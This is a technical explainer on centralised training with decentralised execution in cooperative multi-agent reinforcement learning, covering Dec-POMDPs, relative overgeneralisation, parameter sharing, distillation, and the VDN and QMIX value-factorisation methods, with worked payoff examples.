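# Centralised training with decentralised execution in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning

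## The problem of training a team whose members must act alone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, and in the cooperative case they all receive the same reward. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the most common way to train such a team. During training, the learning algorithm may use information from every agent, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

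Team members must act alone when communication is slow, costly or unavailable. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, mention Mars rovers that must decide which samples to collect, routers that pick a neighbour for each data packet, and queues that accept a job or pass it on based only on their own length and that of their neighbours. An engineer can often build a simulator in which one program has access to every router at once. Training has to use this full view without producing routers that depend on it, because real routers won't have it.

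### The model

Most of this work uses one mathematical model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives it these parts:

- n agents;
- a set S of states of the environment, with a probability distribution b₀ over starting states;
- a set A_i of actions for each agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n);
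- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which yields a single number for the whole team;
- a set O_i of observations for each agent, and a function O that gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action has led to a new state;
- a horizon H (the number of steps) or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

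At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The joint action changes the state and produces the team reward. Each agent then receives its own observation, but does not learn what its teammates did or observed.

The next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. But no agent sees the state, so it pays to remember. Agent i's local history h_i is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received so far, and the joint history h = (h_1, …, h_n) puts all the local ones together. A local policy π_i(a_i | h_i) gives the probability of each action after each local history. The team's joint policy is the product of the local ones:

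π(a | h) = π_1(a_1 | h_1) × … × π_n(a_n | h_n)

Formally, a decentralised joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies, so once the histories are fixed, each agent draws its action independently, with no shared signal to coordinate on. The team optimum is the joint policy of this form with the highest expected total reward from the start. Restricting policies to the latest observation greatly shrinks the search, but such policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones that use the history.

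If every agent saw the full state, the problem would be much easier, because the team could work out the best joint action for each state in advance and each member could play its part. Agents with separate histories cannot do this, and solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is intractable in the worst case. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that the agents also face ordinary partial observability, because even if they pooled all their observations at every step, they would still not know the true state.

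### Values, actors and critics

Learning algorithms for this model come in two families, and both descend from single-agent methods.

Value-based methods estimate how good actions are. The joint value Q(h, a) is the expected future team reward if the team takes joint action a at joint history h and then continues with a given policy. The best-known way to learn such values is Q-learning. For one agent it applies this update after every step:

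Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, h′ is the history after the step, α is a small learning rate, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate, which includes the reward just received, and the old one. A single Q-learner converges to the optimal values if it stores its estimates in a table, observes the full state, explores enough and gradually reduces its learning rate. Deep methods replace the table with a neural network, often a recurrent one that compresses the history into a fixed-size memory, and train it on past steps stored in a replay buffer.

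Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. If ψ stands for the policy's parameters and G for the discounted reward collected from step t to the end of the episode, the simplest version is

ψ ← ψ + α γᵗ G ∇ log π(a | h)

which raises the probability of an action in proportion to the reward that followed it. G is noisy, since it also reflects everything that happened later. Actor-critic methods therefore learn a second function, the critic, which estimates the value V(h) of a history, and they replace G with r + γV(h′) − V(h). That quantity is positive when a step turned out better than the critic expected. The policy itself is the actor. Only the actor chooses actions, so the critic can go once training ends, and nothing stops a designer from feeding it data that no single agent will ever have.

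### Three ways to divide the work

Centralised training and execution treats the whole team as one agent. A controller reads the joint history and issues a joint action, so any single-agent method can be used. In principle this arrangement can match or beat every decentralised one, because the controller can always imitate separate agents. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions, and a sixth agent makes it a million. Scoring each agent's actions separately would take only 50 numbers for five agents. The number of joint observations grows in the same way, and the controller needs a fast and reliable link to every agent for as long as the team operates. Large systems of this kind do exist, such as Amato's example of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II with one central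 agent controlling all units. It handles the huge action space by choosing the parts of an action one after another.

At the other extreme, fully decentralised learning has each agent run a single-agent algorithm on its own history and actions and the shared reward, treating its teammates as part of the environment. This independent learning is simple, scales well, and is the only choice when there is no central training phase, but it has two drawbacks.

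One difficulty is that an agent's teammates change their behaviour as they learn. Independent Q-learning estimates an action's value by averaging over whatever the teammates were doing when the agent tried it, so the estimate can become wrong even if the task stays the same. Single-agent convergence proofs no longer apply because they assume an environment with fixed rules, and each agent's environment includes its changing teammates. A replay buffer makes the problem worse because its older entries record policies the teammates no longer follow. If the agents also sample their buffers separately, they learn from different episodes at the same time. Some early deep systems worked better without the buffer. Decentralised methods also tend to assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update in step, which is already a mild form of coordination.

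The other problem is assigning credit for a shared reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents that collect resources for a shared reward. One agent sees a resource and walks away from it just as its partner picks one up elsewhere. The team reward is positive, so the first agent learns that walking away was good. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) reports such spurious rewards in its experiments. It also reports "lazy agents", where one agent learns to do something useful and another stops trying because its clumsy exploration would hinder the first. Full centralisation did not eliminate these problems.

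CTDE sits between the two. The algorithm may use joint histories, joint actions and even the true state during training, but the policies it produces take only local histories as input. Value-based versions learn a joint value built from individual scores, so that the agents' separately best actions should together form the best joint action (a condition known as individual-global-max, or IGM). Actor-critic versions give the critic the joint information and keep the actors local. CTDE requires a separate training phase, usually in a simulator, so it cannot be used for teams that have to learn while deployed. Training also takes more computation with every agent added, though execution does not.

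### A game that separate learners get wrong

A small game from *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019), a paper on splitting team values, shows what can go wrong. Two agents each choose once from three actions, and both receive the payoff for that pair of actions.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
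| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

There is no hidden state or history, which removes most of what makes a Dec-POMDP hard. The remaining difficulty is that the agents choose their actions separately. The best joint action is clearly (A, A).

Suppose two agents each choose among actions A, B and C, and both receive 8 if they both play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. If both start out choosing uniformly at random, A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 on average, while B and C each earn (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. Each agent therefore learns to play A less often, which makes A worse still for the other. If the partner plays A with probability p, A is worth 20p − 12 and B is worth −12p, so A is the better choice only when p exceeds 3/8. A random partner plays A with probability 1/3, which is slightly too low. The agents drift to B and C and earn 0, although they would earn 8 if both played A.

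Following the gradient of the team's own objective can also lead the agents away from A, so their ignorance of each other does not explain the problem alone. If both agents play A with probability p, the expected team reward is 32p² − 24p. This is 0 at p = 0, falls to a minimum of −4.5 at p = 3/8, and rises to 8 at p = 1. A learner that starts at p = 1/3 and follows the gradient upwards therefore ends at p = 0.

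Random exploration does not solve the pair's problem either. An agent that has settled on B but picks a uniformly random action with probability ε plays A with probability ε/3, which is at most 1/3 and therefore always below 3/8.

This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as the case where agents prefer a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's part in the worse one does better against arbitrary partner actions. It can happen without large penalties. In their own example, the best cell gives a reward of 10, the cells that pair the best action with any other give 0, and the remaining four give 5, 6, 6 and 7. The three actions average 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so agents that go by averages end up at 7. The failure does require at least three actions per agent. It occurs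 in the running game only because C duplicates B's rewards. Without C, A averages −2 and B averages −6.

An older test, the climbing game, has the same trap with more steps. Its payoffs range from −30 to 11. Agents that start with randomly acting partners first settle on a joint action with a payoff of 5. From there, they can raise the payoff to 6 and then 7 by changing one agent's action at a time, but at 7 neither can gain by changing its action alone. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces a similar progression. Researchers still use the game, including in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), where agents play it 25 times per episode, and *QSIM* (2026).

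One solution is to judge an action by the best reward it has ever produced instead of by the average. In the running game, A then scores 8 and B scores 0. Distributed Q-learning, an algorithm from 2000, does this by raising its estimates but never lowering them. If rewards are random, though, it overvalues actions that did well by chance. For example, if (B, B) gives +20 or −20 on a coin toss, its average is still 0, but the estimate for B rises to 20 and stays there, so the learner prefers B to A. Later variants are less optimistic. Hysteretic Q-learning also lowers its estimates, but at a smaller learning rate than it raises them. Wei and Luke's lenient learning begins close to the maximum and moves towards the average as the partners become competent.

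All of these keep training decentralised. CTDE seems more direct, since an algorithm that sees both actions can fill in the nine cells and find the 8. But it still has to turn that table into two separate policies, which is hard. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a calculation for the climbing game in which a critic that sees everything gives each actor the same expected gradient as a critic that sees only that actor's side. Each actor still averages over its partner's actions, and in the running game that average is −5.33 with either critic.

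A different problem, miscoordination, arises from ties. If two agents earn 10 for matching and 0 for not matching, each agent's two actions are equally good, so even agents with perfect value estimates may pick different ones.

### What an algorithm can converge to

A convergence guarantee is a proof that an algorithm reaches a stated kind of endpoint under stated assumptions. This literature uses four kinds of endpoint, and what a guarantee means depends heavily on which one it covers.

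| Endpoint | What it promises | An example in the running game |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point of the value estimate | Further updates leave the learned values as they are | Values of −5.33, −4 and −4, learned from a random partner |
| Local optimum of the policy | No small change to the policies raises the team reward | Both agents play B, worth 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | No agent can raise the reward by changing alone | Both agents play B, worth 0 |
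| Team optimum | No decentralised joint policy earns more | Both agents play A, worth 8 |

The fixed point is the least informative. Those three values are correct for a partner that acts at random, and an agent that acts on them will avoid A.

(B, B) is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switches alone to A lowers the payoff from 0 to −12, and one that switches alone to C leaves it at 0. The payoff is still 8 points below what the agents would get if both switched to A. There is also a worse equilibrium, in which each agent plays A with probability 3/8. Each action then has an expected payoff of −4.5, so neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone. This equilibrium is not a local optimum, because the expected payoff rises if both agents shift their probabilities of playing A in the same direction.

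In this game, every local optimum is also a Nash equilibrium. An agent's expected reward is linear in its own action probabilities, so if a large change to those probabilities would increase the reward, a small change in the same direction would too. With neural network policies, this guarantee fails when the network cannot represent the better response.

Few multi-agent algorithms are guaranteed to reach the team optimum, and the three described here require information that the members of a Dec-POMDP lack. Amato explains that distributed Q-learning, with a rule for remembering which action produced its best estimate, reaches the optimum when every agent sees the state and nothing is random. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* proves this for independent learners in random environments, again provided that all of them see the global state. Wei and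 Luke mention a 2002 algorithm, OAL, that reaches the best equilibrium when agents also see each other's actions. Amato's footnote that no known multi-agent algorithm guarantees the team optimum is therefore too strong if it covers teams that see the full state.

### Where the idea came from

The idea behind CTDE predates machine learning's interest in teams. Amato traces it to the team decision theory of Marschak in the 1950s and Radner in the 1960s, which derives a solution for the whole team and then gives each member its part. Bernstein and colleagues introduced the Dec-POMDP in 2002, and planning research assumed the same split between joint planning and separate execution. In the paper by Oliehoek and colleagues (journal version 2008), a planner with the full model computes all the plans offline and distributes them, and each agent then carries out its own using only its individual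 history.

*Rehearsal Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Decentralized Plans* (Kraemer and Banerjee, 2013) extended the division between centralised planning and decentralised execution to learning, which, unlike planning, does not need a known model. Agents "rehearse" with information they will not have during execution, and learn policies that do not explicitly rely on it. The longer version, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a rehearsal for decentralized planning* (Kraemer and Banerjee, 2016), adds a proof that the algorithm converges in probability under certain conditions.

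In 2016 and 2017 researchers combined independent Q-learning with deep networks and tried sharing one network among all agents. MADDPG (2017) and COMA (2018) trained separate actors with a joint critic, and VDN (2017) and QMIX (2018) split a team value among the agents. In 2019 Son and colleagues described centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) as a recently popular regime. Accounts differ on whom to credit for CTDE. Son and colleagues cite the 2008 planning paper, while Maisonhaute and colleagues name Kraemer and Banerjee's 2016 article as the first instance.

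The disagreement arises partly because the term has no agreed definition. Amato writes that, to the best of his knowledge, CTDE "has never been formally defined", and he takes it to include any information or coordination that is present in learning but absent in execution. By this definition, agents that only share network weights during training are doing CTDE, while agents that agree on random seeds beforehand to keep their replay buffers aligned are a borderline case. *ACPO* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the policies to be separate during training as well. It puts methods that train one central policy and then distil it into local ones in a separate class, the centralised teacher with decentralised students, whereas Amato counts them as CTDE.

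## Choosing what information the agents share during training

Before choosing an algorithm, the designer has to decide what information training may use that the agents won't have during execution. Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) lists network weights, the teammates' policies and a joint value estimate among the options. This comes first because it determines what the simulator must record, and the designer can't recover the true state later from a log that omits it.

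### What training can pool

A critic that receives the true state doesn't have to reconstruct the situation from partial observations, so it is often the easiest kind to train. QMIX, which splits a team value among the agents, feeds the state to a network that sets how the agents' utilities combine. The simulator has to record the state at every step, aligned with that step's observations and actions. This is easy in a game engine, but physical robots may need extra sensors. However, a critic that receives the state without the agents' histories is biased in partially observed tasks. More input is not always better either. Amato reports that MAPPO, a method with a central critic, could do best when people hand-picked the critic's features, which requires knowledge of the task.

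Joint observations let a critic evaluate the team using everything its members have seen. The critic's input grows linearly with the number of agents, so eight agents with 50 numbers each give it 400 inputs. But with each added agent, a fixed amount of data covers a smaller share of the possible combinations of observations. The training log should keep whole episodes in order, because a recurrent network rebuilds its memory from the first step. Many implementations train on shorter windows, such as ten steps, so the memory lacks anything that happened before the window.

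Recording joint actions lets the learner distinguish a bad action from a good one that was paired with the wrong teammate action. In the game that gives a reward of 8 only if both agents choose A, a learner that records both actions can tell which pairs led to 8 and which led to −12. Because the number of joint actions grows so quickly with team size, COMA, another method with a central critic, takes the teammates' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of a single agent's own actions. Mean-field Q-learning also shrinks the input by replacing the teammates' actions with the average effect of an agent's neighbours, as Sharma, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) explain in *Survey of Recent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Utilizing Centralized Training*. The log must hold the actions the agents actually took, including random exploration, or the learner will credit rewards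 to the wrong actions.

In a Dec-POMDP the agents share one reward by definition, but simulators often compute it from parts, such as one point for each package a robot delivers. The team's objective is the sum of these parts. Each robot's own part is a clearer signal of its contribution, but a robot trained only on that part gains nothing by clearing the way for another. Logging both the sum and the parts adds little overhead and leaves the choice open. MADDPG trains one critic per agent because it also covers agents with conflicting goals, but a team with a single reward needs only one critic.

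Gradients can also pass through a network that joins the agents. VDN, the simplest method of splitting a team value, adds up the agents' utilities Q_i and compares the sum with a target y. The gradient of the squared error for agent i's weights is

−2 (y − Σ_j Q_j) ∇Q_i

so the same team error trains every agent, and each agent's own network determines how its weights respond. The simulator supplies nothing extra beyond aligned records, but the trainer has to process all the agents' networks in one calculation, and its memory use grows with the team. DIAL, a method for agents that exchange messages, sends gradients from the receiver of a message back to its sender. This works only if the message channel is differentiable during training.

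Agents can also share their policies during training. In *ACPO*, each agent learns to predict the action probabilities of the teammates that come before it in a fixed order. It trains on the exact probabilities that each teammate's policy produced, which are a less noisy target than the single action the teammate sampled. However, the trainer needs access to every policy to do this.

### What the main algorithms pool

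The six algorithms below are the usual starting points. MAPPO and IPPO (independent PPO) extend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can move a policy. Only MAPPO's critic receives information from the whole team.

| Algorithm | What it pools in training | What it discards afterwards | What each agent needs when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | All local histories, joint actions, the team reward, and one error passed back through the sum | The sum | Its utility network and its own history |
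| QMIX | The same as VDN, plus the true state | The network that combines the utilities | Its utility network and its own history |
| MADDPG | All observations and actions, optionally the state | The critic | Its actor and its own latest observation |
| COMA | All observations (the state in the original version) and actions | The critic | Its actor and its own history |
| MAPPO | Joint observations or the state in the critic, and often the actor's weights | The critic | Its actor and its own observations |
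| IPPO | Network weights, and so every agent's data | The critic, which receives one local history at a time | Its copy of the actor and its own history |

MADDPG's actors originally used only the latest observation, but Amato recommends giving them the history, as in any partially observed task. Sharing little information during training can be enough. IPPO, for example, does not estimate a joint value, yet Amato finds that it usually performs about as well as MAPPO on the standard benchmarks.

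### One network for every agent

Parameter sharing is so common that papers sometimes treat it as an implementation detail. According to Sharma and colleagues, the agents in both QMIX and COMA share network weights, although neither method requires them to.

With parameter sharing, one set of weights computes every agent's utilities or action probabilities. Each agent runs its own copy of the network on its own history, so execution stays decentralised and agents with different histories can act differently. During training, all the agents' data update the same weights, so an episode of 100 steps with eight agents gives the shared network 800 training examples, whereas eight separate networks would get 100 each. These 800 examples are less informative than 800 independent ones because they all come from the same episode.

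To let agents play different roles, designers usually add an agent number to the input as a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 at the agent's own position and zeros elsewhere. With four agents, agent 3 has (0, 0, 1, 0) attached to its observation. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the number for this purpose. The network's first layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the one-hot vector selects one column, so each agent adds its own learned offset to an otherwise identical calculation. If two agents have the same history, any difference in their behaviour must come from that offset.

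Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove how much a team can lose without it. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1, once. They earn 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and they earn nothing otherwise. With four agents, the winning patterns are 0011 and 1100. Since every agent sees the same thing, a shared policy gives each of them the same probability θ of choosing 0. Each winning pattern then occurs with probability θ^(n/2) × (1 − θ)^(n/2), and there are two of them, so the expected reward is

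J(θ) = 2 θ^(n/2) (1 − θ)^(n/2)

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 1/2, so a shared policy wins with probability at most 2/2ⁿ. That is 50% for two agents, 12.5% for four, 3.1% for six and 0.2% for ten. A deterministic shared policy always earns 0 because all the agents make the same choice. With four agents, separate policies win every time if agents 1 and 2 always choose 0 and agents 3 and 4 always choose 1.

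The proof covers only agents with identical policies, although Kuba and colleagues present the result as a weakness of parameter sharing. If the network receives agent numbers, it can represent the rule "choose 0 if your number is at most n/2" and earn 1, but training still has to find that rule. When every agent starts with a probability of exactly 1/2 of choosing 0, the gradient is zero, because raising agent 1's probability makes one winning pattern more likely and the other less likely by the same amount. Small random differences between the agents will push them towards one pattern, but ten agents playing at random win on average only once in 512 attempts, so they have little to learn from at first.

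Identical policies are an advantage in some tasks. In the game that rewards two agents with 10 for matching, two copies of one network always match if they receive the same input and don't explore randomly, whereas separately trained agents may fail to match.

Evidence from larger tasks is mixed, apparently because the agents' jobs differ more in some tasks than in others. Kuba and colleagues tested their algorithm HATRPO, which normally gives each agent its own network, on two simulated robots whose joints they divided among two or six agents. Sharing weights made training noisier and the final policies worse, especially with six agents, though the shared version still beat MAPPO. A robot's joints do different work. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), by contrast, the agents are cars with identical dynamics. They share one network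 with a one-hot index, and the simulations showed no sign that sharing hurt performance.

Agents of different kinds can share weights, and Amato cites work that does this, although Kuba and colleagues write that sharing requires all agents to have the same actions. A common method is to pad the shorter observations and action lists to a common length and block the actions that an agent lacks.

Some methods fall between sharing all weights and training separate networks. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much the agents differ, uses this to group agents that will share weights, and regroups them periodically during training. *Prism* (2026) factors each layer's weight matrix into two shared matrices and a list of numbers called singular values, and each agent learns its own mask over that list. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, an agent's mask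 has 128 numbers, while a separate copy of the layer would have 16,384 weights.

A shared network that takes each agent's number as input is a sensible default for agents of one kind, and a mixed team can have one network per kind. If the task seems to need specialists, a comparison run with separate networks is worthwhile. The simulator must also number the agents consistently. A network trained with four numbers has no input for a fifth agent, and swapping two numbers at deployment swaps the roles that the agents learned.

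### Learning from a teammate's experience

Agents can share data as well as weights. *Emergent Coordination* keeps up to 100,000 transitions from all agents in one replay buffer. It begins training once the buffer holds 1,500 and draws 64 at random for each update. Each transition includes the number of the agent that collected it, so agent 2's experience trains the network's behaviour as agent 2 and affects agent 1 only through the shared weights. Relabelling transitions with the other agents' numbers would make one agent's rare success direct training data for all of them. This is sound only if the agents are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same actions and rewards and their teammates would have responded in the same way.

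Agents with separate networks can exchange experience too, if their observations and actions have the same format. A Q-learner can use a teammate's transitions much as it uses its own old ones. A policy gradient method assumes that the data came from the policy it is improving, so it has to correct for the difference. For a single step by teammate j, the correction multiplies agent i's update by

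π_i(a_j | h_j) / π_j(a_j | h_j)

If the teammate chose an action with probability 0.5 and the learner would have chosen it with probability 0.1, the update is multiplied by one fifth. If the probabilities are reversed, it is multiplied by five, and a few such steps can make training unstable. The log has to store the teammate's probability for each action, along with the action, so that this weight can be calculated.

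Pooled data also go out of date as the teammates learn. Amato describes two remedies from a 2017 paper by Foerster and colleagues. One reweights old data by how likely the current policies are to produce them. The other labels each record with a "fingerprint", such as the episode number, so that the network can tell old records from new ones.

### Copying a teacher that sees everything

Distillation takes a different route. The designer trains a central teacher that receives everything, then trains decentralised students to imitate it.

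*CESMA* (Lin, Debord and colleagues, 2019) starts with a single-agent algorithm, the teacher, that reads all the agents' observations at once and outputs all their actions. The algorithm is designed for continuous outputs, so the network's inputs and outputs grow only linearly with the number of agents. The students, one per agent, then act in the simulator, and at every step the teacher provides the joint action it would have taken as a label. Each student trains on its own observation and its own part of that label. Letting the students act, a technique called DAgger, gives them training data from situations that their mistakes lead to and the teacher would never reach. The simulator must supply the teacher's full inputs in those situations too, so recordings of the teacher's play are not enough.

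The teacher may choose different actions for the same local observation, depending on what the teammates see, and a student can't tell these cases apart. Lin and colleagues show that, over an episode of T steps, the best students fall short of the teacher by at most about T × ε, where ε is the lowest average rate of disagreement with the teacher that the students can achieve. More training can't bring ε to zero if the students lack the information they need to copy the teacher. The actual loss can be smaller than this bound, and Lin and colleagues sometimes found it negligible. One of their tasks, in which agents spread out over landmarks, is an easy case because the agents observe everyone's position and lack only the others' velocities.

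The loss is much larger in a variant of the tiger problem, a standard test of partial observability. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and listening gives −1 and reveals where the tiger is. The teacher receives the true state, so it opens the safe door at once and earns 10. At the start, the student has observed nothing, and its labels are "left" half the time and "right" half the time. Whichever door it learns to prefer, it earns (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. A student trained on the reward could learn to listen first and earn 9, but the teacher never listens, so "listen" never appears among the student's labels.

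Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that this kind of shortfall can persist with unlimited data, using a one-step example with two states, two observations and two actions. Distillation works under a condition they call the deterministic filter. The first observation must reveal the state, and from then on the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state. Agents in a team rarely meet such a condition individually, because each agent's history would have to reveal whatever the teacher uses from the other agents' histories. Amato describes distillation as uncommon for Dec-POMDPs because most centralised policies have no decentralised equivalent.

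Before training students to imitate a teacher, a designer can check whether each agent has enough information to do so. This involves training a network to predict the teacher's actions from one agent's history, then testing it on new episodes. If the error stops falling as data are added, the agent probably lacks something the teacher uses. This may be harmless when the competing actions are equally good, so the designer also needs to compare the students' reward with the teacher's. If the students earn less, the designer can continue training them on the team reward or use a method whose actors never depended on the teacher's inputs.

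### Checking that execution really is decentralised

Agents that choose their own actions may still depend on central information. For example, ACPO's survey of related methods notes that the Multi-Agent Transformer needs an encoder that reads all the agents' observations even at execution. Smaller leaks are easier to miss, such as a simulator that uses the true state to tell each agent which actions are legal. Agents may also share a random seed. In the matching game, two agents that choose randomly with the same seed always match, while agents with independent random choices earn only 5 on average.

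The following check removes the central parts and tests what remains:

1. In the original code, alter the teammates' observations while holding one agent's history fixed. That agent's action probabilities should not change.
2. Export only what each agent will carry: its actor or utility network, its agent number, the starting value of its memory and any fixed constants that scale its inputs.
3. Delete the critic, the mixing network, the state and every encoder that reads more than one agent's data. If an agent no longer runs, it depended on one of them.
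4. Start each agent as a separate program with its own random seed, and feed it its own observations from a recorded episode. With random exploration off, it should choose the recorded actions.
5. Run the separate programs together in the simulator and compare the team reward with the reward measured during training.

An agent can use a model of its teammates and still execute in a decentralised way. In ACPO's version for partially observed tasks, each agent keeps its prediction networks after training but runs them on its own history.

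An agent can pass every step above and still receive observations that no real sensor could provide, so its inputs need checking too. In the 2026 driving simulations, each car receives the relative position, speed and lane of every other car. Execution is decentralised only if a car's own sensors can measure all of this. If the cars would need a radio link, the fair comparison is with methods that let agents communicate.

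## Training by splitting a team value among the agents

Value factorisation is the main value-based method for turning pooled training data into separate policies. It learns one joint value for the whole team, built from the agents' utilities, which are learned scores for each agent's own actions. The joint value can use everything the simulator records, but an agent needs only its own utilities to act.

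### The condition that lets each agent choose alone

The method works only if the utilities and the joint value agree on what is best. Son and colleagues named this condition individual-global-max (IGM). Utilities Q_1, …, Q_n satisfy IGM for a joint value Q at joint history h if

argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n))

where argmax stands for the action with the highest value. On the left the search runs over joint actions, and on the right each agent searches its own actions. For ties, Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare sets: the combinations of individually best actions must be exactly the best joint actions.

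When IGM holds, agents that each pick the action with their own highest utility together choose the joint action that a central controller would pick from Q. IGM also reduces the computation needed for training. A Q-learning target uses the value of the best joint action at the next step, and the learner can find that action by searching each agent's actions separately instead of comparing all the joint actions.

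IGM doesn't require the joint value to be correct. A Q that wrongly rates (B, B) as the best choice in the running payoff game can still satisfy it. The utilities don't have to predict reward either, since an agent's choice depends only on how its utility ranks its actions.

Some joint values can't satisfy IGM. Suppose agent 1 earns the team a point by naming a colour that only agent 2 has seen. Given both agents' histories, the best joint action has agent 1 say "red" when the colour is red and "blue" when it is blue. Agent 1's own history is the same in both cases, so its utilities can't favour the right word each time. Excluding such values does little harm, because no decentralised policy could act on them.

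The running payoff game, where both agents earn 8 for (A, A), −12 if exactly one plays A and 0 otherwise, satisfies IGM because each agent can assign a utility of 1 to A and 0 to the other two actions. The game is hard for the simpler methods because they can represent only some of the joint values that satisfy IGM.

### VDN: adding the utilities up

VDN, from Sunehag and colleagues, uses the simplest construction, Q(h, a) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n). A sum is largest when each term is largest, so IGM holds automatically. The sum is exact only in extreme cases, such as agents that are fully independent of one another, and is otherwise an approximation. Even a team reward that splits into one part per agent doesn't make it exact, because each agent's future rewards can still depend on the true state and on what its teammates do. Amato sets out the training loop, which runs as follows:

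1. Give every agent a recurrent utility network, and make a second copy of all the networks, called the target network.
2. Play an episode. At each step, each agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with its highest utility. Store the observations, actions and team rewards in the replay buffer as one ordered episode.
3. Draw a stored episode, or a batch of them, and run it through the networks from the first step so that their memories match the histories.
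4. At each step, compute the estimate Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i) for the stored actions and the target y = r + γ Σ max Q_i⁻(h_i′, a_i′). The minus sign marks the target network. At the last step of an episode, y is just r.
5. Adjust the current networks to reduce the loss (y − Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i))², treating y as a constant.
6. Every so many episodes, copy the current weights into the target network.

Without the target network, each update would also change the next update's target, which tends to make training unstable. The buffer can hold episodes from older policies because the target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, regardless of what the team did next. After training, each agent keeps its utility network and the sum is no longer used.

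The agents receive only a team reward, so the split must be learned from data. In Sunehag and colleagues' game Fetch, two agents earn the team 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. Each agent's learned utility rose mainly before its own pick-ups and deliveries. One likely reason is that an agent's network can predict only rewards that its own history gives information about. Rewards that the partner earns out of sight raise the agent's utilities at moments that have nothing in common, so their effects tend to average out. Over seven two-agent grid tasks with ten runs each, the versions with a summed value clearly beat both independent learners and a central learner. Sunehag and colleagues left larger teams to future work.

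A sum of per-agent values can't represent an action that is worth more when a partner joins in. Suppose two agents earn 0 if both play A, 1 if only one does and 8 if both play B. The additive table with the smallest squared error gives −1.5 when both play A, 2.5 when only one does and 6.5 when both play B. Both playing B still has the highest value, but that value is 1.5 too low, and in a task with several steps the error carries over into the targets for earlier steps.

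Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) showed this effect with a two-step game in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agent 1 first chooses between a game that always pays 7 and the 0–1–1–8 game. After 5,000 episodes of random play, VDN estimated the payoff of 8 as 6.51, so it chose the game that always pays 7. QMIX estimated it as 8.00, so it chose the other game and received 8.

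### QMIX: a mixing network with non-negative weights

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which takes the agents' utilities as inputs and outputs the joint value Q_tot. The one restriction is that Q_tot must never fall when a utility rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

This is enough because, from any joint action, switching one agent to its highest-utility action never lowers that agent's utility, so it can't lower Q_tot. Switching every agent this way leads to the joint action made of individually best choices, which therefore has the highest Q_tot. If a slope is zero, other joint actions may tie with it.

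A network has this property if its weights are all non-negative and the functions between its layers are increasing. Each mixing layer's weights come from a separate network, called a hypernetwork, which takes the true state as input. An absolute value makes the weights non-negative. The biases, the constants added at each layer, also depend on the state but can be negative, because they don't change the order of any agent's actions. If the state went straight into the mixing network alongside the utilities, Q_tot could never fall as any part of the state increased, but a team's prospects needn't improve as, say, an enemy's x-coordinate increases. Using the state only through the hypernetworks removes this restriction.

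The training loop is VDN's with two changes. The replay buffer also stores the state at every step, and the mixing network replaces the sum in both the estimate and the target:

loss = (y − Q_tot(h, s, a))², with y = r + γ Q_tot⁻(h′, s′, a*)

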